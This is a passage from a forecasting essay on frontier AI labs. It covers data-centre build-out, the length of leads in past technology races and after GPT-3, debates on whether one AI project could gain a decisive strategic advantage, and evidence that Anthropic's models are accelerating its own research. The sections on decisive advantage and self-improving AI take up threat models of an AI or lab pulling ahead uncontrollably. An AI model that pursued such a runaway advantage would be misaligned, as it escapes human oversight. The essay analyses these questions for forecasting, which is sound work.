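| Colossus 2 (xAI) | February 2026 | 1,246 MW | 1.62 GW |
| Prometheus (Meta) | May 2026 | 676 MW | 0.88 GW |
| Abilene (OpenAI) | July 2026 | 824 MW | 1.07 GW |

Three of the four appear to have passed 1 GW by July. Prometheus fell short, partly because in April Epoch AI stopped counting five ordinary data centres and a tent building as part of the site, according to its *Changelog*.

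Even recorded dates are uncertain, as Abilene shows. In April, a post by Oracle, which runs the site, implied that only 200 MW was operating. Epoch AI then moved its date for the site reaching 600 MW from 1 April to late May, and its date for the last two buildings from July to November. In July it put the site at 824 MW, so either construction had caught up or that figure was too high. Epoch AI's figure for Colossus 2 fell to about 946 MW in September, though that is still about 1.2 GW of total power.

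An outside observer made these forecasts when construction was well advanced, so they are an easier test than a company's first announcement. Projects that have barely started can have much longer delays. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40 percent of AI data center* (2026) describes a 1.4 GW project for OpenAI that was due in the second half of 2026. In early April, satellite images showed six cleared plots, with signs of building on only one. The analytics firm SynMax thought one building might be ready by the end of the year but considered 2027 more realistic. At a 1.2 GW site for OpenAI in Milam County, Texas, only one building was under construction. OpenAI replied that its construction programme was on schedule.

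Research firms disagree about how common such delays are across the industry. Sightline Climate estimated that developers would delay or never build 30–50% of the 140 US data center projects due in 2026 (Hiar 2026, *Data center construction delays grow*). SemiAnalysis objected that Sightline's sample leans towards speculative projects by inexperienced developers, and that almost all of the projects Sightline flagged had not begun construction.

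Both could be right, because announced projects and projects under construction belong to different reference classes. MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* reports that 526 of 583 projects announced in 2025 had not reached construction, and that analysts considered only 31 of those highly likely to do so. A forecaster should therefore sort a lab's announced capacity by project stage before adjusting any dates. Plans can also change after construction starts, as when OpenAI dropped a planned expansion at Abilene, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*.

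### Adjusting an announced capacity

Across the sites that Epoch AI tracked, reaching 1 GW took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction. If construction of the 1.4 GW project began in April 2026, it would reach 1 GW only in April 2027 even if it matched the fastest of these sites. The announced date therefore required a faster pace than any of them achieved.

To estimate how much power the site will have on a given date, assume that capacity grows at a constant rate until it reaches 1.4 GW:

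capacity = years since construction began / years needed to reach 1 GW

| Pace | Years to reach 1 GW | End of 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest site | 1.0 | 0.75 GW | 1.4 GW |
| Middle of the range | 2.3 | 0.33 GW | 0.76 GW |
| Slowest site | 3.6 | 0.21 GW | 0.49 GW |

A forecaster would then expect slightly more than half of the announced capacity a year after the announced date, with a range from about a third to all of it. If the 1.4 GW is total power, dividing by 1.3 gives a range of 0.4 to 1.1 GW for computing at the end of 2027.

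The range is probably too optimistic. Many of its times were still forecasts when Epoch AI published them, and Epoch AI dates each milestone to the earliest point when it expects a site to reach that milestone. The range also leaves out sites that stalled before reaching 1 GW, so their delays don't lengthen it. Power may also arrive late in construction instead of steadily.

A forecaster also can't assume that delays at a lab's different sites will average out, because shortages of grid equipment, which Hiar lists among the causes of delay, can hold up several sites at once. But a lab can rent capacity elsewhere while it waits. Epoch AI, for example, lists Anthropic among the users of Colossus 2, which a rival owns.

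### More like a solar farm or an IT project?

Building a data centre seems closer to modular construction than to an IT project, because builders repeat similar halls and fill them with identical racks. A half-finished site can also supply computing power, as Abilene did when its first two buildings were running, whereas a half-finished IT system is often useless. Epoch AI recorded delays of two and four months at Abilene, with no sign of the runaway overruns in the IT data.

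But the halls at a site may share a grid connection, a substation or a permit, and a problem with any of these, or local opposition, could delay every hall. A data centre is therefore less modular than a solar farm, and the record of fossil-fuel power plants may be a better guide to its costs than that of solar power or IT. This remains a judgment, because no comparable distribution exists for data-centre schedules. The IT record is more relevant to labs' software and planned training runs, where one fault can stop everything that depends on it.

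### How long leads lasted in earlier races

The philosopher Nick Bostrom asked in *Superintelligence* (2014) whether one AI project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world. He compared AI with earlier contests over bombs, rockets and other strategic technologies. The table gives the dates of five such contests between the United States and the Soviet Union.

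| Milestone | First | Second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | US, July 1945 | USSR, August 1949 | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | US, November 1952 | USSR, August 1953 | 9 months |
| Intercontinental missile | USSR, August 1957 | US, November 1958 | 15 months |
| Satellite | USSR, October 1957 | US, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Human in space | USSR, April 1961 | US, May 1961 | under 1 month |

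*Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014) summarises Bostrom's finding as gaps of a few months to a few years between competing projects. Bostrom concluded that the importance of such a gap depends on how fast AI improves once it approaches human ability. A project six months behind is still a serious competitor if this final stage takes many years, but if it takes weeks, the leader could finish before the second project begins that stage. He also argued that if progress accelerates, a project that starts only slightly later could be far less capable when the leader reaches superintelligence.

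The gaps depend on the definition of each milestone. The Soviet device of August 1953 got only part of its energy from fusion, and the first Soviet bomb of the modern two-stage type came in November 1955, three years after the American one. The first American in space did not orbit the Earth, so the gap in crewed spaceflight grows from under a month to ten months if the milestone is orbital flight.

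The rank calculation gives a sixth exchangeable race a 67% chance of a gap between one month and four years. But these races are not independent. The same two countries ran all five, and three of the five gaps come largely from one rocket programme, because the Soviet Union used versions of the same rocket for its missile, its satellite and its first astronaut. The magazine Natural History describes the missile tests of 1957 as precursors to the satellite launches.

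Third and later countries took much longer. Britain tested a fission bomb seven years after the United States, France more than 14 years after and China 19. China sent its first astronaut into space in 2003, 42 years after the Soviet Union. These gaps reflect both when a government decided to pay for a programme and how hard it was to catch up, and most countries never tried. Only competitors that were already trying are a fair comparison for labs racing each other.

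The effect of a lead is also hard to predict from its length. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years but did not take over the world.

### How long others took to match GPT-3

A closer precedent is GPT-3, which OpenAI published in May 2020. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022) traces how other developers caught up. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, after seven months. The first successful replication, Meta's OPT-175B, took 23 months. Cottier counted a model as a replica if it had the same architecture and scored within 2% of the original.

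The seven-month figure runs from the date OpenAI published GPT-3 to the date DeepMind produced a better model, Gopher. Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have published GPT-3 four months earlier than it did, so the gap between the two finished models was probably closer to a year. DeepMind did not publish Gopher until December 2021, so OpenAI's lead would have appeared to outsiders to last 19 months.

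Different obstacles held back different followers. DeepMind and Google already had the chips, data and engineers, but Cottier thinks they had not realised how useful a model like GPT-3 would be. Most others lacked mainly computing power and, to a lesser extent, expertise. EleutherAI, an independent group of researchers, tried to catch up but had not succeeded by 2022. Catching up also became cheaper with time. Cottier estimated that the final training run cost about $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B. Newer chips, which were up to six times as efficient, explain part of the difference.

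Publicity about what GPT-3 could do helped followers most. Cottier estimated that if OpenAI had not published its results, another group would have taken about six months to discover them, with a 90% range of 1 to 18 months. These cases show that the same lead can last 7, 19 or 23 months, depending on what counts as catching up. They are not a guide to present lags, which for most leading labs were under eight months in August 2026.

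### Can one project pull far ahead?

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued since 2008 about whether one AI project could outpace all the others. Hanson takes the outside view, arguing that most innovations are small, that progress usually comes from many of them at many firms, and that even very successful firms remain a small part of the world economy. He therefore expects AI to improve through many contributions that spread between projects, with no single project outpacing the rest. Yudkowsky replies that human inventors are the wrong reference class because their inventions did not redesign their brains, whereas an AI that improves its own design could use each improvement to make the next.

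The argument depends partly on whether progress comes in a few large steps or many small ones. Suppose two equally capable labs each gain an average of 14 index points a year from n equal advances that arrive at random. After a year, the standard deviation of the gap between them is

14 × √(2/n)

With 100 small advances a year it is two points, or less than two months of progress, but with four large ones it is ten points, or more than eight months.

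Hanson infers from academic citations that AI research is unlikely to depend on big breakthroughs much more than other fields do. In every field a few papers receive far more citations than the rest, and the distribution looks much the same across fields once each paper's citations are divided by its field's average. This evidence is indirect, because citations measure how often researchers refer to a result, not how much it improves a system.

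The labs' record so far fits Hanson's view fairly well. Even OpenAI's o1, a six-point jump equal to about five months of progress at the recent rate, led for only a little over three months. This record cannot refute Yudkowsky's prediction, which is about AI that does most of the research itself.

In a contribution to KatjaGrace's article, the researcher Paul Christiano argues that a small group with better technology usually sells or leases it, because a technology is worth more when more people use it, and larger groups then catch up. He calculated that a team with a budget of $1 billion would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outproduce the rest of the world, a jump he thought conceivable but unlikely. The labs are now larger, and at Anthropic's October 2026 run rate of $81 billion, the same calculation requires only about a 120-fold increase.

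Sales can also strengthen the leader. A RAND report models how a country or bloc with better AI could earn more from using it, reinvest the income and widen its lead until rivals can no longer catch up. The outcome depends on whether the leader's advantage grows faster than its ideas spread.

In AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo disputes the claim that gradual progress rules out a decisive lead. He lays out the argument for that claim, which is that trade and theft spread technology and coalitions form against whoever is ahead.

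*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* shows that the effect of faster progress on a lead depends on how much labs share new ideas. Suppose the leader is seven points ahead, which is six months at 14 points a year, and progress then doubles to 28 points a year. If the follower has to rediscover every idea itself, it stays six months behind and the gap grows to 14 points. If nearly all new ideas reach both labs at once, the gap stays close to seven points and the lead shrinks to about three months.

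### What state programmes can teach about companies

Annual spending on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, peaked at 0.4% of US economic output, according to *Are you really in a race?*. The same share today would be about $120 billion, close to what OpenAI's Stargate data-centre programme would spend each year at $500 billion over four years. This makes the Manhattan Project a fair comparison for how quickly an organisation can spend and build, although the government did not need investors or customers to pay for the bomb.

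The comparison is much weaker for leads. The US government kept its bomb designs secret, and the Soviet Union needed spies to get some of them. A lab sells access to its best public model, so its rivals can learn from it much more easily. The four-year nuclear gap is therefore a poor estimate of how long a commercial lab's public lead will last.

If labs kept their best models to themselves, rivals would have less to copy, and outsiders could misjudge who was ahead. The website Alpha History recounts how the first Soviet satellite overturned American assumptions that the Soviets lagged in rocket technology. On a smaller scale, DeepMind had Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, for a year before the public knew.

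Choosing bombs and rockets as the reference class also assumes that being first matters a great deal. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* compares AI with electricity and cars instead. Thomas Edison grew rich from electricity, but every developed country now has it and the balance of power did not change. Forecasters need to decide which of these technologies AI resembles if they want to predict what OpenAI would gain from being first. If they only want to predict when a rival will match OpenAI's current model, they can use the past lags between AI labs.

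## When does a developer stop resembling its class?

Past lags between AI labs are a good guide only if the labs keep developing AI in much the same way. The most serious objection to reference-class forecasting is that its successes come from easier problems. In the experiments where the outside view did well, people predicted another case from the same population, such as how late they would buy Christmas presents based on when they bought them in earlier years. A commenter on Daniel Kokotajlo's post *Taboo "Outside View"* concludes that if a new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another, the forecaster is making an analogy and shouldn't claim the outside view's track record.

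Kokotajlo complains that people now use "outside view" for many kinds of reasoning besides counting outcomes in a reference class. He recommends dropping the term and naming the actual method. He recalls someone arguing that only the outside view can help us understand an AGI takeoff (a rapid rise of AI to far beyond human ability), because nobody has seen one. Kokotajlo thinks this is backwards, since the outside view would work much better if there had been many takeoffs to learn from.

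A forecaster can apply the comment's rule to the labs' scores. On 13 August 2026, the best models of the seven labs other than Anthropic were spread over 6.5 index points. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, it led the next lab by five points, which is less than that spread, so by this measure Anthropic still resembled the others. But scores reflect research a lab has already done, so a change in how it does research will appear in them only later.

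The first of three replies to the objection is that a reference class differs from an analogy only in degree. Even the Christmas shopper has to decide whether to count the last ten years or only the years since having children.

Second, inside-view models also rest on analogies. Models of AI research often use an equation that economists first fitted to American manufacturing, and estimates from other fields of how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Someone who rejects rival labs as a comparison for OpenAI but accepts manufacturing still has to defend that choice.

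The third is that claims to be exceptional have their own base rate of proving right, although a short list of such claims about AI gives mixed results. OpenAI's revenue has so far outpaced a projection that had no US precedent. But according to Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the AI Futures Project's scenario AI 2027 overestimated the length of research tasks that AI can do in practice by a factor of more than 100.

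These replies justify starting from a reference class. They don't justify ignoring evidence that one lab has changed.

### AI that speeds up its own development

A structural break is a change after which the process that produced the past data no longer operates. The main candidate is AI starting to speed up a lab's own research, which Yudkowsky made central to his argument with Hanson. Whether this would cause a lasting acceleration depends on which of two opposing effects is stronger. Better AI increases the amount of research a lab can do, but each further improvement takes more research because the lab has already found the easier ideas.

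Suppose a lab needs twelve months to gain its next 14 index points. Each such gain multiplies its research effort by a, and the following gain requires b times as much effort. Then

time for the next gain = time for the last gain × b / a

If a is 1.5 and b is 1.2, successive gains take 12, 9.6, 7.7, 6.1 and 4.9 months. If the values are swapped, they take 12, 15 and almost 19 months, so progress slows despite the help from AI. A single speedup therefore does not show that a lab will keep accelerating.

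As in the earlier example of a doubled pace, acceleration widens the leader's gap in points if rivals have to rediscover every idea themselves. But spillovers could speed up everyone. If the leader sells its best model, researchers at other labs may use it too. A lab can limit spillovers by keeping its best model or methods to itself. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company had withheld details of its acceleration partly because they could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

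### Has Anthropic's progress accelerated?

Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and people still supervised the work. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, who extrapolated the data to Claude leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027. But Claude could lead a large share of the work without speeding up progress much if people still do the parts that limit the overall pace.

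METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

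METR's main public evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Alternative analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might be too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other labs.

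The estimate also depends on models the public can't use. Zvi notes that the released models alone are consistent with a single jump, when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged pace. Todd's May 2026 article *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reported outside estimates that put Mythos on Epoch AI's existing trend. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR had data on three newer internal models, which finished training between July and October. Including recent unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from 1.7 to 1.9.

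Some of Anthropic's acceleration may be catching up, as Naam argues. Anthropic's best public model was 6.6 points below Epoch AI's trend line in September 2025 and about six points above it in November 2026. Its score rose by roughly 25 points a year, while the line rose by 14. Catching up can explain the gain that brought Anthropic up to the line, but not the gain beyond it. The comparison overstates Anthropic's gain because it ends on the day of a major release. It also combines scores from different editions of the index.

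### How much of it comes from AI?

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration and called this estimate very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their finding doesn't directly contradict METR's claim about training compute, since spending also covers staff, data and experiments, but it leaves less of the acceleration to attribute to AI.

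Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. METR's judgment is still worth more than a company announcement, since its staff saw that evidence. But readers have to rely on METR's interpretation, and METR's staff said much of the evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated how much AI would have to speed up researchers to double a lab's pace. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. She divides progress into growth in training compute and improvements in methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to supply all of the acceleration:

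required speed-up in methods = 1 + (A − 1) / s

Here A is the new overall pace of progress divided by the old one, and s is the share of earlier progress that came from better methods. If s is one half, methods must improve three times as fast as before to double the overall pace.

Methods also depend on two inputs, researchers' work and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally. If compute for experiments stays the same, the speed-up in researchers' work then has to be the square of the speed-up in methods, so the threefold speed-up in this example requires a ninefold one in researchers' work. Allowing for uncertainty about the acceleration and its causes, she estimates 4 to 9 times. She raises this to perhaps 10 because ideas get harder to find.

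These equations are very sensitive to the starting estimate. With s still at one half, an overall pace of 1.3 times requires researchers to work 2.6 times as fast, and a pace of 3 times requires them to work 25 times as fast. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff reported working about 12 times as fast with their best internal model. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence. Staff put little effort into their answers, and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

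### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at which AI helps the company make as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. In August, Anthropic reported an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. METR calculated an acceleration by a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of Anthropic's report, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by that date.

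On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that Anthropic based this decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Anthropic did not say in the filing how much acceleration it expects or when. A forecaster should therefore treat the announcement as an insider's forecast, not as a second measurement that confirms METR's.

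### Benchmarks compared with everyday research

Naam's evidence against an imminent break comes from OpenAI and Google, which have published data on how often their models complete real research tasks. At Google, models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about nine minutes. At OpenAI the figure was about 16 minutes, after Naam adjusted it upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Estimates of these task lengths based on the ECI and METR's benchmark tasks were 41 times too long for Google and 33 times too long for OpenAI.

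Part of the difference arises because METR's task times are for a generally skilled programmer, and an expert in the particular field could be up to ten times as fast. Accounting for this still leaves a three- to fourfold difference. Naam also found that, from June to October, the length of real tasks OpenAI's models could complete grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend implied.

This growth rate matters more for a structural break than the difference in level. If the real task length were always a thirtieth of the benchmark estimate, both would double at the same rate, and the real task length would reach any given value about five doublings after the benchmark estimate did. A benchmark estimate that keeps growing faster than the real task length suggests that benchmark gains carry over only partly to the work that would speed up research.

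METR and Naam could both be right, because METR's conclusion covers well-specified tasks at Anthropic and Naam's covers messier work at OpenAI and Google. A forecast of OpenAI's ECI score depends mostly on well-specified tasks, which are what benchmarks contain, while a forecast of whether AI will keep speeding up research depends more on messy ones. OpenAI and Google reported their own task data, and Anthropic has published nothing comparable.

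### Forecasting with a possible break

A forecaster who is unsure whether a break will happen can combine two scenarios in a mixture. If p is the probability of a break,

P(score above x) = (1 − p) × P(above x without a break) + p × P(above x with a break)

For OpenAI's best public model in December 2027, the class forecast ran from 165 to 186 starting from the trend line, and from 171 to 192 starting from Claude Fable 5.2's score. Averaging the endpoints of these ranges gives a 90% range of 168 to 189. A normal distribution with a mean of 178.5 and a standard deviation of 6.5 fits this range and can represent the scenario without a break.

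In the second scenario, OpenAI improves at twice the trend rate for a year. This adds 14 points and raises the mean to 192.5. The standard deviation is 10 instead of 6.5 because the size of the acceleration is uncertain too.

| Probability of a break | Median | 90% range | Chance of a score above 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 178.5 | 168 to 189 | 0.05% |
| 10% | 179.2 | 168 to 194 | 2.3% |
| 25% | 180.6 | 169 to 201 | 5.7% |
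| 50% | 184.0 | 170 to 205 | 11% |

Raising the probability of a break from zero to 25% moves the median by two points, the lower end by one and the upper end by 12. It also makes a score above 200 more than a hundred times as likely. At a break probability of 10%, the break scenario accounts for 98% of the chance of exceeding 200, so more work on the rival labs' gaps would not change that chance much.

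The forecast also depends on the assumed size of the break. With a break probability of 10%, the chance of a score above 200 would be 2.3% if OpenAI's pace doubled after a break and about 7% if the pace tripled. A forecaster should therefore publish the probability and the scenario together.

The probability is hard to estimate from history. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence that three of four capability measures had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models. That is one upward break in the 3.75 years since GPT-4. At a constant rate, the chance of at least one more in the next year would be 1 − e^(−1/3.75), or 23%. An estimate based on a single event could easily be several times too high or too low, and this break affected the whole field rather than one lab.

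METR's assessment supports a probability above one half that Anthropic's pace has already doubled, at least on benchmarks. Something like 25% seems reasonable for OpenAI, because the evidence for a doubling comes mainly from a rival and OpenAI's own task data are evidence against it. A forecast that starts halfway towards Fable 5.2's score already includes part of Anthropic's recent gain, so the second scenario should cover only further acceleration to avoid double-counting.

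Deliberate slowdowns could make a developer less likely to stop resembling its class. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) quotes Amodei's promise that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to improve future models, which Häggström considers far too short. Researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait, so it probably slows progress only a little. Amodei also wants Congress to require every frontier lab to wait 60 to 90 days, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. The internal models METR examined finished training roughly one to two months apart, so a 90-day wait could leave researchers at least one model behind.

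A long pause or a loss of funding would be a break in the other direction and need a third scenario. That scenario would mostly make scores near the bottom of the range more likely, since OpenAI's best score can't fall below the 169 it has already reached.

### Signs that would justify a higher probability

Several observations would be more likely with a break than without one:

- One lab's lead goes outside the historical range. Since GPT-4, no model has led the index for much longer than three months, so it would be unusual if Fable 5.2 were still ahead in March 2027. A ten-point lead over every other lab would be stronger evidence, because even o1 raised the record by only six points.
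- Internal models pull further ahead of released ones. Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026 and is now withholding some newer models from general release until its misuse filters improve, according to Tech Trenches. A delay for safety reasons says little about research speed, so the forecaster needs internal scores as well as dates.
- Success on real research tasks starts to improve as fast as success on benchmarks. If the task length in OpenAI's data began doubling every few months, Naam's main argument against a break would no longer hold.
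- A lab keeps up its faster pace without faster growth in compute, staff or spending. This would make AI a more likely cause than the inputs Imas and Garicano studied.

The other labs' progress would help show whether the break is specific to one lab. If METR's estimate for all developers rose from 1.4 towards 2, the likely explanation would be spillovers or a common cause, and the forecaster should raise the projected frontier for everyone. If only Anthropic accelerated, its rivals' lags in points would grow and their records would become a poor guide to Anthropic's future.

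Suppose the forecaster starts at 10% and sees a sign that is four times as likely with a break as without one. The odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, which is a probability of 31%. A second, independent sign of the same strength would raise it to 64%. But a single strong model could produce both a record lead and a large gap between internal and released models. Those two signs may therefore be one piece of evidence, and the forecaster shouldn't multiply the odds by four for each.

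## How accurate have such forecasts been?

Nobody can score a forecast for December 2027 yet, so the case for trusting these ranges depends on the accuracy of similar past forecasts. Most of the evidence on that comes from construction.

### Construction projects

*Reference class forecasting*, by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, reviewed 61 articles on the method published between 2001 and 2025 and found results that were favourable on the whole but uneven. In one of the larger tests, on 420 public buildings in Turkey, researchers raised planners' estimates by percentages based on past overruns. This method gave the most accurate forecasts before the buildings had been designed, but once detailed designs existed, two statistical methods that started from the detailed estimates did better. A forecast of a lab's score is more like the early case when made a year ahead and more like the late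 one when made a week before a release.

*Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) compared the method with two common alternatives, one that simulates a project many times with random variations and one that extrapolates from the work done so far. Reference-class forecasting performed best for both cost and time. But according to Cantarelli and colleagues, the test used a single construction project, and the method performed best only when the past projects closely resembled it. One of the three criteria was also stability, on which a forecast that planners fix before work starts can hardly be beaten.

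In several other comparisons, the effect of the method can't be separated from the effect of the kind of project. Liu, Wehbe and Sisovic (2010), in *The accuracy of hybrid estimating approaches*, studied 52 Australian road projects whose planners combined a reference class with a fixed percentage for contingencies. The estimates compared well with historical results. Estimates that modelled the risks of each component separately looked even more accurate, but they were for water projects, which may be easier to predict.

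The study with a sample closest in size to a reference class of frontier labs covered the cost of dismantling nine US nuclear plants. Reference-class forecasting tended to do better than traditional methods at high confidence levels but sometimes did worse at moderate ones. This is mildly encouraging for readers who mainly want the ends of a range, though nine cases are too few to show much about rare outcomes.

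Other results are clearly negative. A study of 110 Icelandic transport projects found no pressing reason to adopt the method, because the existing estimates were already fairly accurate. *The Processes of Public Megaproject Cost Estimation* (2019) followed a 23.6-billion-kroner Danish project that missed its objectives even though its planners had used a reference class. The article concludes that the method does not make estimates more accurate, because the people who apply it bring their own biases.

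Only a count over many projects can show whether a forecast's stated probabilities are right. For rail projects, Flyvbjerg's data suggest adding 40% to the cost estimate for an even chance of staying within budget, and 68% to cut the risk of an overrun to 10%. If planners add 40%, half of their projects should still overrun, so the outcome of one project can't establish whether the forecast was accurate.

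This record is hard to apply to AI labs for two reasons. Comparison with past projects improves forecasts largely by correcting a known bias among planners, and AI forecasts have no consistent bias to correct. The project studies also draw on dozens or hundreds of cases with separate budgets and builders, whereas there are few AI labs and they depend on one another.

### Forecasting tournaments

Tournaments come closer to the problem of forecasting a lab, because their questions vary and many have no obvious precedent. US intelligence agencies sponsored a four-year series on world politics and economics. The organisers randomly assigned some forecasters to a training course that covered base rates, updating on new evidence and averaging independent estimates. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that less than an hour of this training improved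 accuracy by 6 to 11% over the control group.

They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened. It runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete certainty in the wrong answer. Someone who gives 70% to an event that then happens scores 0.3² + 0.3², or 0.18. An improvement of 6 to 11% lowers this to about 0.17 or 0.16, the score for a forecast of about 71% or 72%.

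Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause than most of the project studies. But the gain is small, and it is the effect of the whole course. Chang and colleagues left the question of which parts of the training helped to future work, so nobody can credit the gain to base rates alone.

### Forecasts of AI in 2025

The website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast AI progress to the end of 2025, and Epoch AI later compared their median answers with the results. Most respondents had worked or studied in AI, usually for five years or less, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

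Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, forecast three of the same benchmarks with a formula. They fitted a straight line to frontier models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers, and extended it to January 2026. They then converted the projected ratings into benchmark scores with an S-shaped curve.

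| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Survey median | Pimpale and colleagues | Result, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | – | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | – | 40.7% |

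The survey medians were almost exactly right on two benchmarks and 20 points too low on Cybench. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the recorded result was 66.3%, but a later correction to 72.6% doubled the error. On Cybench, some forecasters had expected labs to avoid publishing high scores that might alarm people. Others argued from the difficulty of the tasks without extending the existing trend.

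The SWE-bench forecast is less impressive than it looks. By the time some people answered, OpenAI's o3 had already raised the best score to 71.7%. A forecaster who assumed no further progress would have missed by nine points, hardly worse than the median forecast, which missed by seven. Faulty tests may also have held scores down. Epoch AI doubted this, partly because models had between them solved 87% of the problems. But in February 2026 OpenAI reported that it had audited 138 problems and found that at least 59% of them, or about 16% of the benchmark, had tests that rejected correct answers.

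Pimpale and colleagues chose their method by testing six on 38 older models. They sorted the models into four groups by release date, then used each method to predict the scores of every group after the first from the groups before it. For frontier models, the chosen method had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from release dates and almost 20 for predicting them from training compute via the Chatbot Arena rating.

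Some of those test periods lasted only two months, while the real forecasts looked about eleven months ahead. The errors for SWE-bench and Cybench were 6 and 16 points, a typical error of about 12, so the formula remained reasonably accurate over the longer period. It did much worse on RE-Bench, where METR had made little effort to get the best performance from the models whose scores were available. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that this could make the forecast too low. Their best guess for when a model would score 1, the level of a human expert, was December 2026, with a 95% range from August 2025 to May 2033. The result fell inside that range, which was wide enough to include almost any plausible result.

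The survey and the formula both overestimated SWE-bench scores and underestimated Cybench scores. They are not independent tests, since both started from similar data and covered the same year.

All of these forecasts concern the frontier as a whole. The RE-Bench result came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and Epoch AI thought Anthropic's or OpenAI's latest model might have done better if someone had tested it. The same forecast for OpenAI alone would have had no result to compare it with.

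### Forecasts about particular labs

The survey did include questions about one lab, OpenAI, which assigns risk levels to its models. Forecasters gave the probability that each level would rise during 2025. The medians were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, and 65% for model autonomy. All three levels rose. The medians' average Brier score is 0.515, slightly worse than the 0.5 from answering 50% every time. Many forecasters had doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help with CBRN weapons.

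Three answered questions are too few to judge the forecasters. OpenAI itself decides when a risk level rises, so forecasting a lab's risk level partly means forecasting its policy. In April 2025, OpenAI removed a fourth category, persuasion, which left the question about that category without an answer.

Forecasters did worst on revenue. Their median forecast for the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but Epoch AI put the actual figure at $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but even triple the correct figure would have been only $19.2 billion. FutureSearch's May 2025 forecast for OpenAI alone has also been too low so far. Epoch AI's forecast dates for individual data centres were more accurate, with three of four sites apparently on time.

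### Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI"

In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, to arrive in late 2026 or early 2027. This inside-view forecast is hard to score because Anthropic gave neither a probability nor a precise test.

Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, interprets "powerful AI" as AI that could do virtually all of the work of AI research without human help, along with most other work that people can do remotely. It counts Anthropic's forecast as wrong if AI systems obviously can't do any of this by the start of July 2027. The article assumes that Anthropic meant a probability of about 50% and gives its own estimate as 6%.

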